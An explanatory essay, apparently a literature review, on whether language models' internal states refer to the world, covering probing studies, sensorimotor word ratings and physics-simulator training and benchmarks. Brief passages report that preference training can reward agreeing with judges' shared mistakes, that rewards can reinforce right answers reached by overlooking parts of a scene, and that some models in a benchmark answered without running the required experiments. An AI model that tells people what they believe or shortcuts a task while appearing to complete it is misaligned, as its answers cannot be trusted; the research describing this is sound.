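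Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it. Every effect carries information about its cause, so the first condition alone would make nearly everything a representation. It would also leave no room for error, since smoke can't misrepresent anything. The second condition makes error possible. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping kept past hearts, and the animals that had them, in existence, so a heart that doesn't pump is failing to perform its function. Likewise, certain cells in the brain's visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. When three notched discs are arranged so that people see the edges of a triangle nobody has drawn, these cells respond to an edge that isn't there and so misrepresent the scene.

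Models meet the first condition indirectly. Uranium affects physicists and their instruments, the physicists write about it, and training on that writing shapes the model. Most people come to think about uranium in roughly the same way, although they don't depend on other people's reports for everything.

The second condition is harder to meet, because a model's basic training rewards it for predicting the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière base their main argument on the next stage, when developers train a chatbot on people's preferences. In a simplified case, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make such answers more probable. This preserves and strengthens internal states that help produce true answers because they carry information about the facts. Carrying that information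 thereby becomes their function, and whether they succeed at it depends on how the world is.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, more tentatively, that prediction alone can sometimes be enough for a model to refer to the world. There are far more ways to describe a situation than situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising sentences. Researchers trained one network only on records of moves in the board game Othello and found internal states that tracked the board. When they altered those states, the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. But Othello has strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect the same to happen only in limited domains. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also treats reference by text-only models as a serious possibility,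 but warns that a match in structure is not enough. For example, the veins of a leaf might happen to match the streets of a town without being a map of it.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) goes further and finds strong evidence, under each of several leading theories of representation, that a model's internal activity represents the world. All this work relies on experiments as well as definitions. Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, thinks recent experimental results make it premature to cite a lack of grounding as a reason to dismiss models as accounts of human language.

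The second condition's reliance on history has a strange result. If an untrained network's random starting weights happened to be identical to those of a fully trained model, it would answer every question in the same way. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that none of its states would refer to anything until it had some training of its own. Anyone who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the condition.

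### Whose facts does training select for?

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, finds it odd that a relatively marginal stage of training should determine whether a model refers, when the earlier stage explains most of what is impressive about models. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system has meaningful internal states is a separate matter from how impressive it is. Many simple animals have such states, and a complex system could produce impressive output without any.

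A more troublesome objection comes from within teleosemantics. According to *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, prediction gives a model states that represent which words occur together, and preference training then redirects those states towards what people believe. When the people judging its answers are right, a model earns the same reward for tracking the facts as for tracking their beliefs, so its success can't show which of the two the training selected for. But when the judges are wrong, training rewards agreement with them, so if most of them think that bats are blind, it will favor that answer. The simplified example above avoids this problem only by assuming that the judges can recognise the truth. *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) raises a similar worry, that models are open to truths about the world only through the people who supply the data and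 feedback, and that those people can easily distort those truths.

Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that judges are trying to pick out the truth, so their mistakes add noise to the selection without changing its purpose. I expect that reply to work better for scattered mistakes than for a misconception that most judges share. Some training doesn't use judges. If a model is rewarded when its program passes a set of tests, the reward depends on what the program does when it runs, whatever anyone believes about it. This helps explain how a model could refer to things in code, but not how it could refer to bats.

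A reader of Coelho Mollo and Millière's 2026 summary objected, conversely, that the conditions are too easy to meet. Engineers also tune an industrial oven's controller until its internal states keep the temperature right, so perhaps the controller refers to temperature. This is less of a problem than it first seems, because the claim is only about reference and doesn't imply understanding.

### Bodies and extra senses

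The two conditions imply that reference requires neither a body nor several senses, because a model trained on text alone could meet both conditions. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a body and several senses aren't sufficient either. CLIP, for example, is a model that receives both images and words. But its training rewarded only correct matches between photographs and captions, and didn't clearly select for states that track the things in the photographs.

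Connecting a language model to a robot body does not by itself give the model's states new functions. In SayCan, a robot system from 2022, a language model broke a spoken instruction into steps, and separate software moved the robot. The developers did not train the language model further on whether the actions worked, so repeated failures, such as dropping cups, would not have changed the function of any state in the model.

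Vision-language-action models, by contrast, take images and instructions and output robot movements. Training them to move successfully can select for states that carry information about the cup, which may strengthen whatever reference the model already had. In their 2026 summary, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as examples.

SayCan wouldn't satisfy Harnad either, because he requires the system itself to learn by acting and being corrected. In *Vector Grounding?* he allows that a language model that was also an autonomous robot "would have a shot at it" if its abilities came close to a person's. The two sides therefore agree that attaching a body is not enough, but disagree about whether anything can refer to the world without one.

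### Is there a problem to solve?

Gubelmann thinks that the symbol grounding problem doesn't arise for language models. The problem came from a theory of the human mind, associated with the philosopher Jerry Fodor, on which thinking consists of manipulating symbols in an unconscious inner language. Nobody speaks this language, so something has to explain how its symbols come to mean anything. English doesn't need such an explanation, because its sentences get their meaning from a community's norms about when to say them, which is why "This is a dog" means something and "tkr br drkg" doesn't. These norms leave patterns in text, and a model can learn them from those patterns.

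The problem would return if words got their meaning by corresponding to things, as Bender and Koller suppose, but Gubelmann argues that this theory is less convincing than the pragmatic one. It would also return if models had an inner language. Fodor posited one in people to explain how they can produce endlessly many new sentences and reason systematically. In 2024, Gubelmann saw no solid evidence that models could do either, but accepted that the argument would need to be reconsidered if research gave decisive reasons to posit such a language. Models have since written very long, computer-checked proofs, which makes it harder to say that they can't reason systematically, though a correct proof doesn't show whether anything like symbols produced it.

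The pragmatic theory also predicts that there is no linguistic task that models must fail because they lack grounding, and so far this prediction has held up better than the one about the octopus. But this is weak evidence for the theory, because Harnad's complaint applies even to a model that converses perfectly. The norms for "dog" also cover more than sentences, since they include saying "dog" when there is a dog in front of you, which a model with no camera never has occasion to do. Gubelmann (2024) grants in a set of workshop slides that, on the philosopher Robert Brandom's version of pragmatism, a model doesn't understand meaning.

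Piantadosi and Hill take a related view, that a word's meaning lies in its role in thought and can exist without reference. This works well for "and", whose meaning is more or less given by the inferences it allows, but it is less clear that it works for "water". *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether the theory applies to models, because the theory relies on non-linguistic representations that models don't start out with. The paper does accept that training on text can produce internal states that track parts of the world.

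### Referring correctly and reasoning badly

Suppose a model recommends the water thermometer for the fridge. Coelho Mollo and Millière would say that its internal states may well refer to water, and that it has reached a false conclusion about water. Gubelmann would say that it has used the word "water" according to the norms and produced a false sentence. Harnad and Floridi would say that the person reading the advice supplies the connection to water. The thermometer fails whichever account is right. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a model's accuracy doesn't settle whether its states refer, since a model that sometimes hallucinates can still have states that do.

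The accounts give different advice to someone building a grounded system. Harnad would have the system learn to handle objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière would look at what its training rewards, and would expect no gain in grounding from attaching an unchanged model to a robot. Floridi and colleagues recommend better source material, tools and verification, so that more of what people take from a model has support.

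As with the robot and the wall, feedback can correct a particular mistake whichever account is right. But even if a model's states do refer, the model can make mistakes because they refer to something slightly different from what people mean. Coelho Mollo and Millière take seriously the possibility that training leads a model to divide up the world in ways that don't match human concepts. A state that seems to stand for friction might track stickiness instead. The model would then be right about chewing gum and tape but wrong about a dry rubber sole, which grips the floor without sticking to it.

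## How much of the world do models recover from text?

If a model's internal state for friction actually tracked stickiness, ordinary conversation might not reveal the mismatch. Researchers look for such mismatches by comparing a model's internal states with facts about the world, or by comparing its answers to questions about hundreds of words with people's answers.

### Maps and dates

A model trained on text has never seen a map, but people mention Lyon alongside Grenoble more often than alongside Osaka. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tested whether such patterns leave something like a map inside a model. They ran the names of 39,585 places through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and recorded the model's internal vector at the last token of each name. They then fitted a linear probe, a simple formula that turns these vectors into predictions.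 If *A* is a table with one vector per place and *Y* is a table of latitudes and longitudes, the probe is the set of weights *W* that minimises

‖*Y* − *AW*‖² + λ‖*W*‖².

The first term penalises wrong coordinates. The second penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting chance patterns in the sample, and λ sets the strength of this second penalty.

On places not used to fit it, the probe for the largest model reached an R² of 0.91, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The same method gave 0.84 for the year historical figures died, but only 0.36 for locations within New York City, many of them obscure.

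A probe may pick up information that the model never uses. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark found a single neuron in the smallest Llama-2 model whose activity tracked the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model a work's title and creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activity at different values. The decade the model predicted changed with the neuron's activity.

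They also pointed out a weakness in the probing method. If the vectors record only which country a place is in, the probe could learn from its training examples where each country lies and put every French town in the middle of France. The geography would then be in the probe rather than the model. When they left one country at a time out of the training examples, the probe tended to put that country's places in the right direction from everywhere else but not in the right location. They considered this weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

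Three years later, Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, reran the test with static word vectors, which are much cruder. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers summarising which other words a word tends to occur with, so no network processes the name. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name and fitted the same kind of probe. A second version used one static vector for each Wikipedia article, so it was already clear which Paris a name referred to.

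| Vectors given to the probe | R², latitude / longitude | Median error for places | R², year of death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static, averaged over the words in the name | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 |
| Static, one for each place or person | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 |
| Llama-2, smallest version | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 |

Llama-2 is clearly better than the averaged word vectors on places, but much of its advantage comes from getting the country right. Using the average position of places in each place's true country as the prediction gives an R² of about 0.96. Within countries, Llama-2's predicted latitudes correlate only weakly with the true ones (0.35). When Barenholtz left out a whole continent at a time, every set of vectors did worse than guessing the average.

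The words behind these results show how text can indicate where a place is without giving coordinates. The vectors for the names of eastern places are closer to those for British spellings such as "learnt", while the vectors for western places are closer to those for the names of American universities. These associations help to separate Australia from Ohio but are little help in locating a town within Ohio.

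Barenholtz doesn't conclude that models have no maps. The largest model in these tests had 7 billion parameters, and the tests did not cover interventions such as the one on the date neuron. Whichever account is right, models get real information about places from text. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) used simple projections to recover the order of dates and places even from the output vectors of models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

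### Colours and everyday objects

*Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021) found that text-trained models reflect part of the structure of colour perception, which should be harder to learn from text because people rarely write down how alike two shades look. Researchers often measure this against CIELAB, a colour space in which distance roughly matches how different two colours look. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that text-only models encode aspects of that space.

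The match depends on the layer and on the wording of the colour description. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that it peaks in the middle layers and fades towards the output, where the network has to predict the next token. At its peak, the match was three to four times stronger for descriptions containing a basic colour term, such as "bright red", than for those without one, such as "dull teal".

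Training a model only to predict text can give it an arrangement of concepts for everyday objects that looks quite human. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mainly studied a version of LLaMA3-70B trained this way. Each prompt listed some descriptions with their matching words, then gave a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and the model had to supply the word "moon". With 24 examples in the prompt, it gave exactly the intended word 89 per cent of the time. The researchers treated the vector the model formed from each description as its representation of the concept, and compared these vectors with human judgments.

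The distances between vectors correlated at 0.78 with people's ratings of how similar two words are, against 0.46 for static word vectors. Vectors also put objects into human categories, such as animals or food, with 91 per cent accuracy. The researchers then used the vectors to place things on 52 scales, such as animals by speed. The median correlation with human ratings was 0.82, and the weakest was for clothing ranked by age. The vectors also predicted some of the brain activity of people looking at pictures of the objects, mostly in areas that handle higher-level visual information.

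The match was poorer when people judged by sight. They looked at pictures of three objects and picked the odd one out. The model's vectors predicted their choice 52 per cent of the time. Guessing would give 33 per cent, and disagreement among people limits any predictor to about 68 per cent. The worst errors came when people based their choice on colour or texture.

These tests mostly cover things that can be photographed, and each prompt included a description of the concept. Xu, Zhang and colleagues note that a model may not use the same representations when it writes ordinary text.

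### The senses and movement

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at what text leaves out, using two surveys in which thousands of people had rated words. One covers seven features not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or large something is. The other covers six senses (including awareness of the inside of the body) and actions with five parts of the body. The surveys share 4,442 words.

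The researchers gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini almost the same instructions as the human raters. When the researchers asked how strongly the model experienced a word through a sense or a movement, it kept replying that it had no body, so they asked how strongly human beings experience the word that way.

For pleasantness, the correlation between the models' ratings and people's average ratings ranged from 0.78 for PaLM to 0.93 for GPT-4. GPT-4's correlation was 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand and arm. PaLM's agreement with individual people on movement clustered around zero. The researchers also compared each model's agreement with individual people to those people's agreement with each other. The last column of the table gives the number of cases in which they found no reliable sign that the model's agreement was lower.

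| Kind of feature | Number of features | Model–feature pairs | Pairs with human-level agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not tied to a sense | 7 | 28 | 16 |
| Senses | 6 | 24 | 4 |
| Movement | 5 | 20 | 2 |

All six cases in the bottom two rows were GPT-4's.

Xu, Peng and colleagues also tested whether words that are similar in people's ratings are similar in models' ratings. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, for example, but pasta is more like noodles once taste and appearance count too. The researchers calculated the distance between every pair of words from a person's ratings, did the same with a model's ratings, and correlated the two sets of distances. On this measure, the GPT models were only slightly less human-like for the senses than for features not tied to a sense, but much less human-like for movement. PaLM and Gemini were about equally weak on the senses and movement.

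Xu, Peng and colleagues suggest that models are weak on movement because people may describe their movements less often than what they see or hear, or because concepts of movement may depend more on having a body.

More recent models largely match people on the senses, but not on movement. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 statements, such as "I relate this word with human emotion." The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an average correlation of 0.76 with people, while the estimated correlation between two panels of people was 0.87. On the five sensory statements, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all scored about 0.85 or higher. On the one statement about movement, they scored 0.43, 0.39 and 0.12.

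Larger model size improved scores for the senses, where Llama 3.1 rose from −0.16 with 8 billion parameters to 0.73 with 70 billion. It didn't reliably improve scores for movement, where the mid-sized Gemma 3 12B scored highest, at 0.69.

### Do images help?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM on text alone. Xu, Peng and colleagues found that the more closely a feature is related to sight, the more GPT-4 tended to improve on GPT-3.5. This relationship explained 70 per cent of the variation in improvement across the 18 features, compared with 26 per cent for Gemini's improvement on PaLM. But the companies disclose little about how they train these models, so other differences between the models could have produced some of the improvement.

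Newer evidence is less favourable to images. Alibaba's Qwen3 models come in text-only versions and versions that also take images. Chlapanis and colleagues found that the text-only model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.81 on the sensory ratings, while the image version of the same size scored 0.30. This shows that a fairly small model can rate sensory features well without images. It doesn't show that images do harm, because the two models may differ in other parts of their training.

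### What comes to mind for "justice"

Someone asked about "justice" might picture a courtroom or remember being angry. "Grounding" here means the mix of experiences a person ties to a concept, which is closer to sensorimotor than to referential grounding. The main experiments in *The Grounding Gap* tested what models produce when they aren't told which kinds of experience to consider.

The first experiment used 293 abstract nouns from an earlier study. For each noun, ten people had written down four properties, situations or associations that came to mind, and each model did the same ten times. A smaller language model then sorted every answer into one of four categories. For "sympathy", for example, "hug" counts as sensorimotor, "friends" as social, "joy" as an internal state and "sun" as a verbal association. The smaller model agreed with the researchers' labels 67 per cent of the time,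 and two researchers agreed with each other 69 per cent of the time. Using the researchers' labels instead changed the main result by only about 0.01 on average.

A model matches people if it gives each kind of answer for the same words they do. For example, if people give many more emotional answers for "grief" than for "theory", the model should too. For each of the four categories of answer, Chlapanis and colleagues correlated the human and model shares across all 293 words, then averaged the correlations.

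| | Average correlation with people | Answers about internal states | Verbal associations |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.97 (estimated) | 32.5% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.37 | 15.9% | 39.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.30 | 13.5% | 44.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 | 13.5% | 48.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.26 | 7.6% | 47.9% |

The best of the 21 models, Llama 3.1 70B, reached only 0.38. Larger models did not reliably do better, and Gemma 3 27B came last at 0.20, behind the 12B and 4B versions. Models resembled one another more than they resembled people. They gave about as many sensorimotor answers as people did, but often for different words.

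In the second experiment, the task was to give five clues from which a partner could guess a word. For 235 abstract words, the best model scored 0.37, compared with 0.92 between groups of people. This helps to rule out the possibility that the first result arose because people had responded to German nouns and the models to English translations. For concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, and the human figure was again 0.92. The gap therefore seems to be wider for abstract concepts but still large for concrete ones, although Chlapanis and colleagues interpret it as specific to abstract concepts.

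Several changes to the first experiment failed to close the gap:

- Asking for 8 or 12 properties left answers about internal states at about half the human rate or less.
- Telling models to recall moments when they had personally experienced the word made all three models tested less human-like.
- Telling them to write the first things an ordinary person would think of raised Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.34 but did almost nothing for GPT-5.4.
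- Using versions of two small models trained only to predict text gave 0.41 and 0.45. The finished versions scored 0.37 and 0.36 with the same prompts.

The last result suggests that later training makes models somewhat less human-like in this respect. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the prediction-only models needed extra worked examples to follow the task, and these can influence the answers. Images didn't help here either, and the two Qwen3 models that accept them scored 0.02 and 0.10 lower than their text-only counterparts.

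The same models did much better when they only had to rate words. On the 93 words in both the rating test and the first experiment, models reached 78 per cent of the possible agreement with people when rating, but 32 per cent when listing properties. So a model can identify a word as emotional when asked to rate it, yet leave emotion out when listing the word's properties.

### Looking for the missing features

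If models can rate these dimensions, they should carry the information internally. Chlapanis and colleagues looked for it in two Gemma 3 models using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something people can recognise.

The researchers took 425 nouns, some strongly sensory, emotional or social and others simply abstract. For each noun, another model wrote ten riddle-like sentences that ended with it. The researchers cut off the last word and recorded which features were active in the Gemma model as it was about to supply the word. They kept the features that responded to at least five nouns of the same kind, then checked whether their activity followed human ratings on a different set of words.

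For most dimensions, the best feature correlated with the ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8, sometimes more closely than the model's own ratings did. The correlations were weaker for space, quantity and time. The features also matched the dimensions less closely than the correlations suggest. One that correlated with sensory ratings responded mainly to food, and one that correlated with time ratings responded to advantages and setbacks.

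The researchers then steered the smaller model by holding a feature at a high value while the model listed properties. The social feature increased social answers by 14.7 per cent, the internal-state feature increased answers about internal states by 9.4 per cent, and the sensory feature increased sensorimotor answers by 5.3 per cent. The features therefore influence what the model writes, but steering doesn't close the gap, because people find "grief" more emotional than "theory" and holding a feature at one value pushes the answers for both words in the same direction.

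Word associations might explain some of the feature results, as they did for the maps. Barenholtz tested averaged static vectors on stories that didn't name the character's emotion. The vectors identified the correct emotion out of twelve 41 to 51 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent by guessing. Stories about grief share vocabulary even when they don't use the word "grief".

### Training on people's ratings

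If the problem is that people seldom write down what things feel like, one remedy is to train the model on their ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on human ratings of 2,358 words for six senses and five kinds of movement, then tested it on 1,572 other words.

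Training on English ratings raised the correlation between the model's distances and people's from 0.19 to 0.72. Before this training, the model rated "shouter" similarly across all the senses and movements. Afterwards its ratings peaked at hearing and at actions with the mouth, as people's do. The same training also raised the score on Dutch words from 0.13 to 0.64. A model trained only on Dutch ratings of the senses improved on movement too, from 0.11 to 0.35. Taste improved less than most dimensions, perhaps because people rate nearly all words low on it, so the examples contain little to learn from.

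The benefit depended heavily on the form of the training. When the researchers instead trained the model on multiple-choice questions about the senses, its ratings hardly improved, and on five of the eleven dimensions they did not improve at all. This suggests that the large gains came from learning to rate words, and perhaps not from broader knowledge of sensation that the model could use elsewhere. Wu and colleagues did not test whether the model trained on ratings would mention more sensations when describing a concept freely, where Chlapanis and colleagues found the larger gap.

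The ratings are also still symbols. They measure how strongly people associate "velvet" with touch, but not what happens when a wet cup slides across the fabric. Harnad's objection still applies, because a model trained this way has never handled anything.

### Being like people and being right

Whether a model is wrong when it differs from people depends on the question. How strongly people experience flowers by smell is a question about people, so a model that disagrees with a large survey is probably wrong. But there is no correct list of properties for "justice". Even in the guessing game, the correlation measures whether models and people gave similar kinds of clues, not whether a partner could guess the word from them. If a model responds to "gravity" with "mass" and "orbit", and a person responds with "falling" and "heavy", neither is wrong.

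A model can also score well on agreement with people by repeating a mistake they share, just as training can reward a model for saying that bats are blind if most of the judges believe it. Probes for coordinates avoid this problem because a city's latitude doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. High agreement also isn't always evidence of understanding. The word surveys were public before companies trained the newer models, so the ratings may have been in some of those models' training data.

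How much the difference matters depends on the abstraction. An engineer loses nothing if a model's account of friction leaves out how it feels to slip. But people's experience of fairness or grief is a large part of those concepts. A model drafting a hospital's rules for giving families bad news might cover documents and procedures but leave out the family's fear, even though it would rate "bad news" as highly emotional when asked.

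If a model's internal state for friction actually tracked stickiness, human ratings wouldn't expose the error, because people connect both with touch. Asking the model whether a dry rubber sole will slip on a polished floor would reveal more, as long as someone then checked the answer by trying it.

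## How does running a simulation correct an AI's reasoning?

A physics engine is a program that computes motion from physical laws written by people. It can show whether a rubber sole slips on a polished floor if someone specifies the friction between them. It starts from a description of a scene, including each object's shape, mass and position. For each small step of simulated time, it calculates the forces on each object, updates the object's velocity and moves it slightly. MuJoCo, a Google DeepMind engine used in much of this research, typically takes hundreds of these steps per simulated second.

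Without a simulator, a model has to work out a system's behaviour in text, which gets harder as there is more to keep track of. *MechReasoner* (Gusicuma and Freitas, 2026) measured this by testing nine models on 1,120 text-only questions about 18 electrical, mechanical and thermal devices. A simulator that lists the ways a mechanism could behave was used only to write the answer key. GPT-5.5, the best of the nine models, correctly answered 76.1 per cent of the simplest quarter of the questions and 38.0 per cent of the most complex quarter.

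Researchers have given models access to physics engines in three ways. The engine can answer a question, supply training problems, or let the model run its own experiments.

### The engine as an oracle

Suppose two baseballs, X and Y, fall from rest at the same height, and X is heavier. GPT-3, a leading language model in 2022, answered that X would fall faster. After seeing worked examples of step-by-step reasoning, it wrote down the right formula, *a* = *mg*/*m*, and still concluded that the heavier ball accelerates more, although the two masses cancel. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Mind's Eye*, corrected it with MuJoCo in four steps:

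1. A small language model, trained for this job, turns the question into a scene file. The file puts two balls at the same height and replaces "heavier" with numbers, a mass of 10 for X and 1 for Y. Its last line names the kind of scene and the property to report, which here is acceleration.
2. A control program runs the scene and records the balls' velocity, acceleration and energy. The engine divides the force on each ball by its mass, so both balls accelerate equally.
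3. The program picks out the accelerations and fills in a stock sentence, which states that X and Y will have the same acceleration.
4. It adds this sentence to the question as a hint. GPT-3 continues the text and answers that both balls reach the ground together.

Liu and colleagues tested this on 39 tasks covering six kinds of scene, such as collisions and sliding boxes, with 100 questions per task. They also supplied some results about the wrong property, such as acceleration when the question was about velocity, and some that were false.

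| What the largest GPT-3 received | Accuracy without examples | Accuracy with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 24.0% | 38.2% |
| The question and the correct result | 51.9% | 84.2% |
| The question and a result about the wrong property | 30.4% | 54.3% |
| The question and a false result | 24.6% | 39.6% |

The correct simulation result raised accuracy by 27.9 points without examples and 46.0 points with them. The average gains across six models of different sizes were smaller, at 18.4 and 34.2 points. False results removed almost all of the gain, which shows that GPT-3's answers depended on the hint's content, not just its presence. Removing the word "Hints:" made hardly any difference.

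However, the same engine produced both the hints and the answer key, so a hint matched the key whenever the scene file was right. The experiment therefore tested whether GPT-3 could use a correct result, not whether the engine simulated the world accurately.

GPT-3 still had to reason from a correct simulation result to an answer. Without examples, the hints raised its accuracy on falling objects only from 22.2 to 30.3 per cent, perhaps because it had to infer from equal accelerations that the balls would land together. With examples, accuracy rose from 44.5 to 89.8 per cent. In one failure, two objects fell from different heights, and the hint was again that their accelerations were equal. The model answered that the higher one would land first and added, "The reason is unclear." The hint was correct but left out the difference in height, which determined the answer. A version of GPT-3 trained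 to follow instructions used the hints much better, improving from 68.6 to 99.1 per cent with examples.

### The engine as a teacher

Mind's Eye doesn't change GPT-3. Without the hint, the model would again answer that the heavier baseball falls faster. *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators* (Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues, 2026) uses MuJoCo to train models that then work without it. Its method, Sim2Reason, starts with a scene and generates a question about it, so nobody has to translate a question into a scene.

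A program picks ready-made parts, such as a mass hanging from a pulley, and joins them at permitted points. Each part comes with MuJoCo code and a sentence describing it, so the scene and its description should match. MuJoCo runs the scene while the program records how everything moves. If an acceleration suddenly jumps, the program cuts the recording off there, because a block may have hit a pulley or fallen off a slope, events the description doesn't mention.

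The program then chooses an object, a quantity and a moment, and generates a question such as "What is the velocity of block A after 3 seconds?" The model being trained writes several solutions. A solution receives a reward if its final answer is within 5 per cent of the simulated value, and training makes rewarded solutions more probable. The margin allows for the engine's rounding and approximation.

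A model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Suppose a scene contains a falling block and a cart tied to it by a string that stays slack. A model that overlooks the cart still gets the block's speed right, and the reward reinforces the habit of overlooking parts of the scene. Sim2Reason therefore removes one part of the scene at a time and reruns the simulation. It also replaces moving joints with rigid ones, which catches questions that a model could answer correctly while treating a block and the movable wedge beneath it as one object. If any of these changes leaves the answer the same, the program discards the question, which removes about 15 per cent of questions.

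The filter made a large difference to the smallest model. Prabhudesai and colleagues tested models on 77 mechanics questions from the International Physics Olympiad, a contest for school students. The smallest model scored 5.7 per cent before training, 7.1 per cent after training on unfiltered questions, and 13.2 per cent after training on filtered ones.

| Model | Olympiad score before training | After training |
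|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.7% | 13.2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 35.6% | 40.0% |

Qwen2.5-32B answered about four more questions correctly out of 77. A gain that small could be partly luck, but all five models tested improved, and Qwen2.5-32B also improved on three other sets of physics problems. Its score on problems from an Indian entrance exam rose from 34.4 to 52.3 per cent.

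It is less clear how much of this came from learning physics. When the researchers trained the smallest model on 17,000 mathematics problems instead, its Olympiad score rose to 10.0 per cent, an increase more than half as large as the one from simulation. Practice on any problems with checkable answers seems to help, and practice on simulated physics helps more. The form of the training also matters, since Qwen2.5-32B's score fell to 15.9 per cent when it learned to imitate 200,000 solutions written by stronger models.

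There are some signs that the models learned general rules. They trained only on questions with numbers, yet all four Qwen2.5 models also improved on questions that use letters instead and have a formula as the answer. Qwen3-30B did not improve on these questions. Qwen2.5-32B also solved a problem about a rocket leaving a planet near a star, a scene that Sim2Reason had no parts for building. It failed all eight attempts before training and succeeded in four of eight afterward.

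Sim2Reason's reward, like a reward for passing software tests, doesn't depend on any judge's beliefs. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of reference, it could therefore select for internal states that track motion, at least as the physics engine computes it.

### The engine as a laboratory

*PhysMent* (Chan, Jha and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose which experiments to run, which Mind's Eye and Sim2Reason do not. It has 105 MuJoCo scenes and 26 tools, with which a model can push an object, let time pass, read a velocity, add an object or look for hidden ones. Each question omits some of the information the model needs, so the model has to choose what to measure.

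In one scene, a block sits on a ramp and the model has to find the coefficient of static friction, which measures how strongly the surfaces resist starting to slide. The model should tilt the ramp gradually until the block moves. If the block moves at 14 degrees, the coefficient is the tangent of 14 degrees, or about 0.25.

Chan and colleagues gave seven models 5, 10, 15 or 20 turns per scene and told them the limit. A model could use several tools in each turn, and running out of turns counted as a wrong answer.

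| Model | 5 turns | 10 turns | 15 turns | 20 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 29.5% | 50.4% | 51.4% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K-2.5 | 27.4% | 37.1% | 46.7% | 56.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 42.3% | 51.4% | 48.6% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 51.4% | 49.5% | 48.6% | 50.5% |
| GLM-5 | 46.7% | 37.7% | 48.6% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 39.6% | 42.3% | 40.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.7% | 24.8% | 35.2% | 27.6% |

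Only Gemini and Kimi improved steadily with more turns. The models did worst on 15 scenes that involve a single physical concept but need more than three experimental steps, with average scores from 1.7 to 36.7 per cent. Chan and colleagues conclude that models struggle with experimental procedure more than with physics. Difficulty with procedure can't fully explain the low scores, because every model did better on another 15 scenes that also need more than three steps and combine several concepts.

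In the recorded runs, models neglected feedback in two ways. DeepSeek R1 had five turns for the block on the ramp but answered after two. It calculated a slope from the block's coordinates and never tilted the ramp. Qwen 3.5 had to find how long a two-metre pendulum takes to swing back and forth. It failed to set the pendulum moving, ran the simulation for only a tenth of a second, and used the textbook formula when it saw no motion. Its answer was close enough to be correct, so a correct answer does not prove that a model used the laboratory.

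Other runs went wrong because a model relied too heavily on the simulator. In one, the scene file contained the wrong friction values, so when Kimi K-2.5 pushed two blocks with equal force, the one labelled "low friction" slid 0.1 metres and the one labelled "high friction" slid 4 metres. Kimi noted that this contradicted physics but relied on the measurement anyway. In another, GPT-5.5 had to calculate the energy of a spinning disc whose mass was 2 kilograms in the question but 3.14 kilograms in the simulator. It used the simulator's figure and got 19.6 joules instead of the answer key's 12.5.

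These scenes were at fault at least as much as the models. In another scene, GLM-5 correctly identified the rope under greater tension but was marked wrong because the answer key gave the number of the weight hanging from it. Chan and colleagues also found that the automatic marking had rejected 150 sound answers across 33 scenes because of rounding, wording or format. The scores are therefore a rough guide to how well the models experiment.

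Chan and colleagues also measured what share of the quantitative claims in each model's reasoning came from an earlier tool result. The share was 74 per cent for GLM-5 and 51 per cent for DeepSeek R1, but DeepSeek R1 was slightly more accurate on average. Qwen 3.5, the least accurate model, had a share of 71 per cent. Quoting measurements doesn't help if the model picks the wrong ones or draws the wrong conclusion from them.

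*DiscoverPhysics (2026)* is designed to separate these two faults. An agent has a limited number of rounds to work out the hidden force law of a simulated world, and that law may not appear in any textbook. In one version the agent chooses the experiments, and in another it only interprets their results. Any difference in performance between the two should come from the choice of experiments.

### Current models as experimenters

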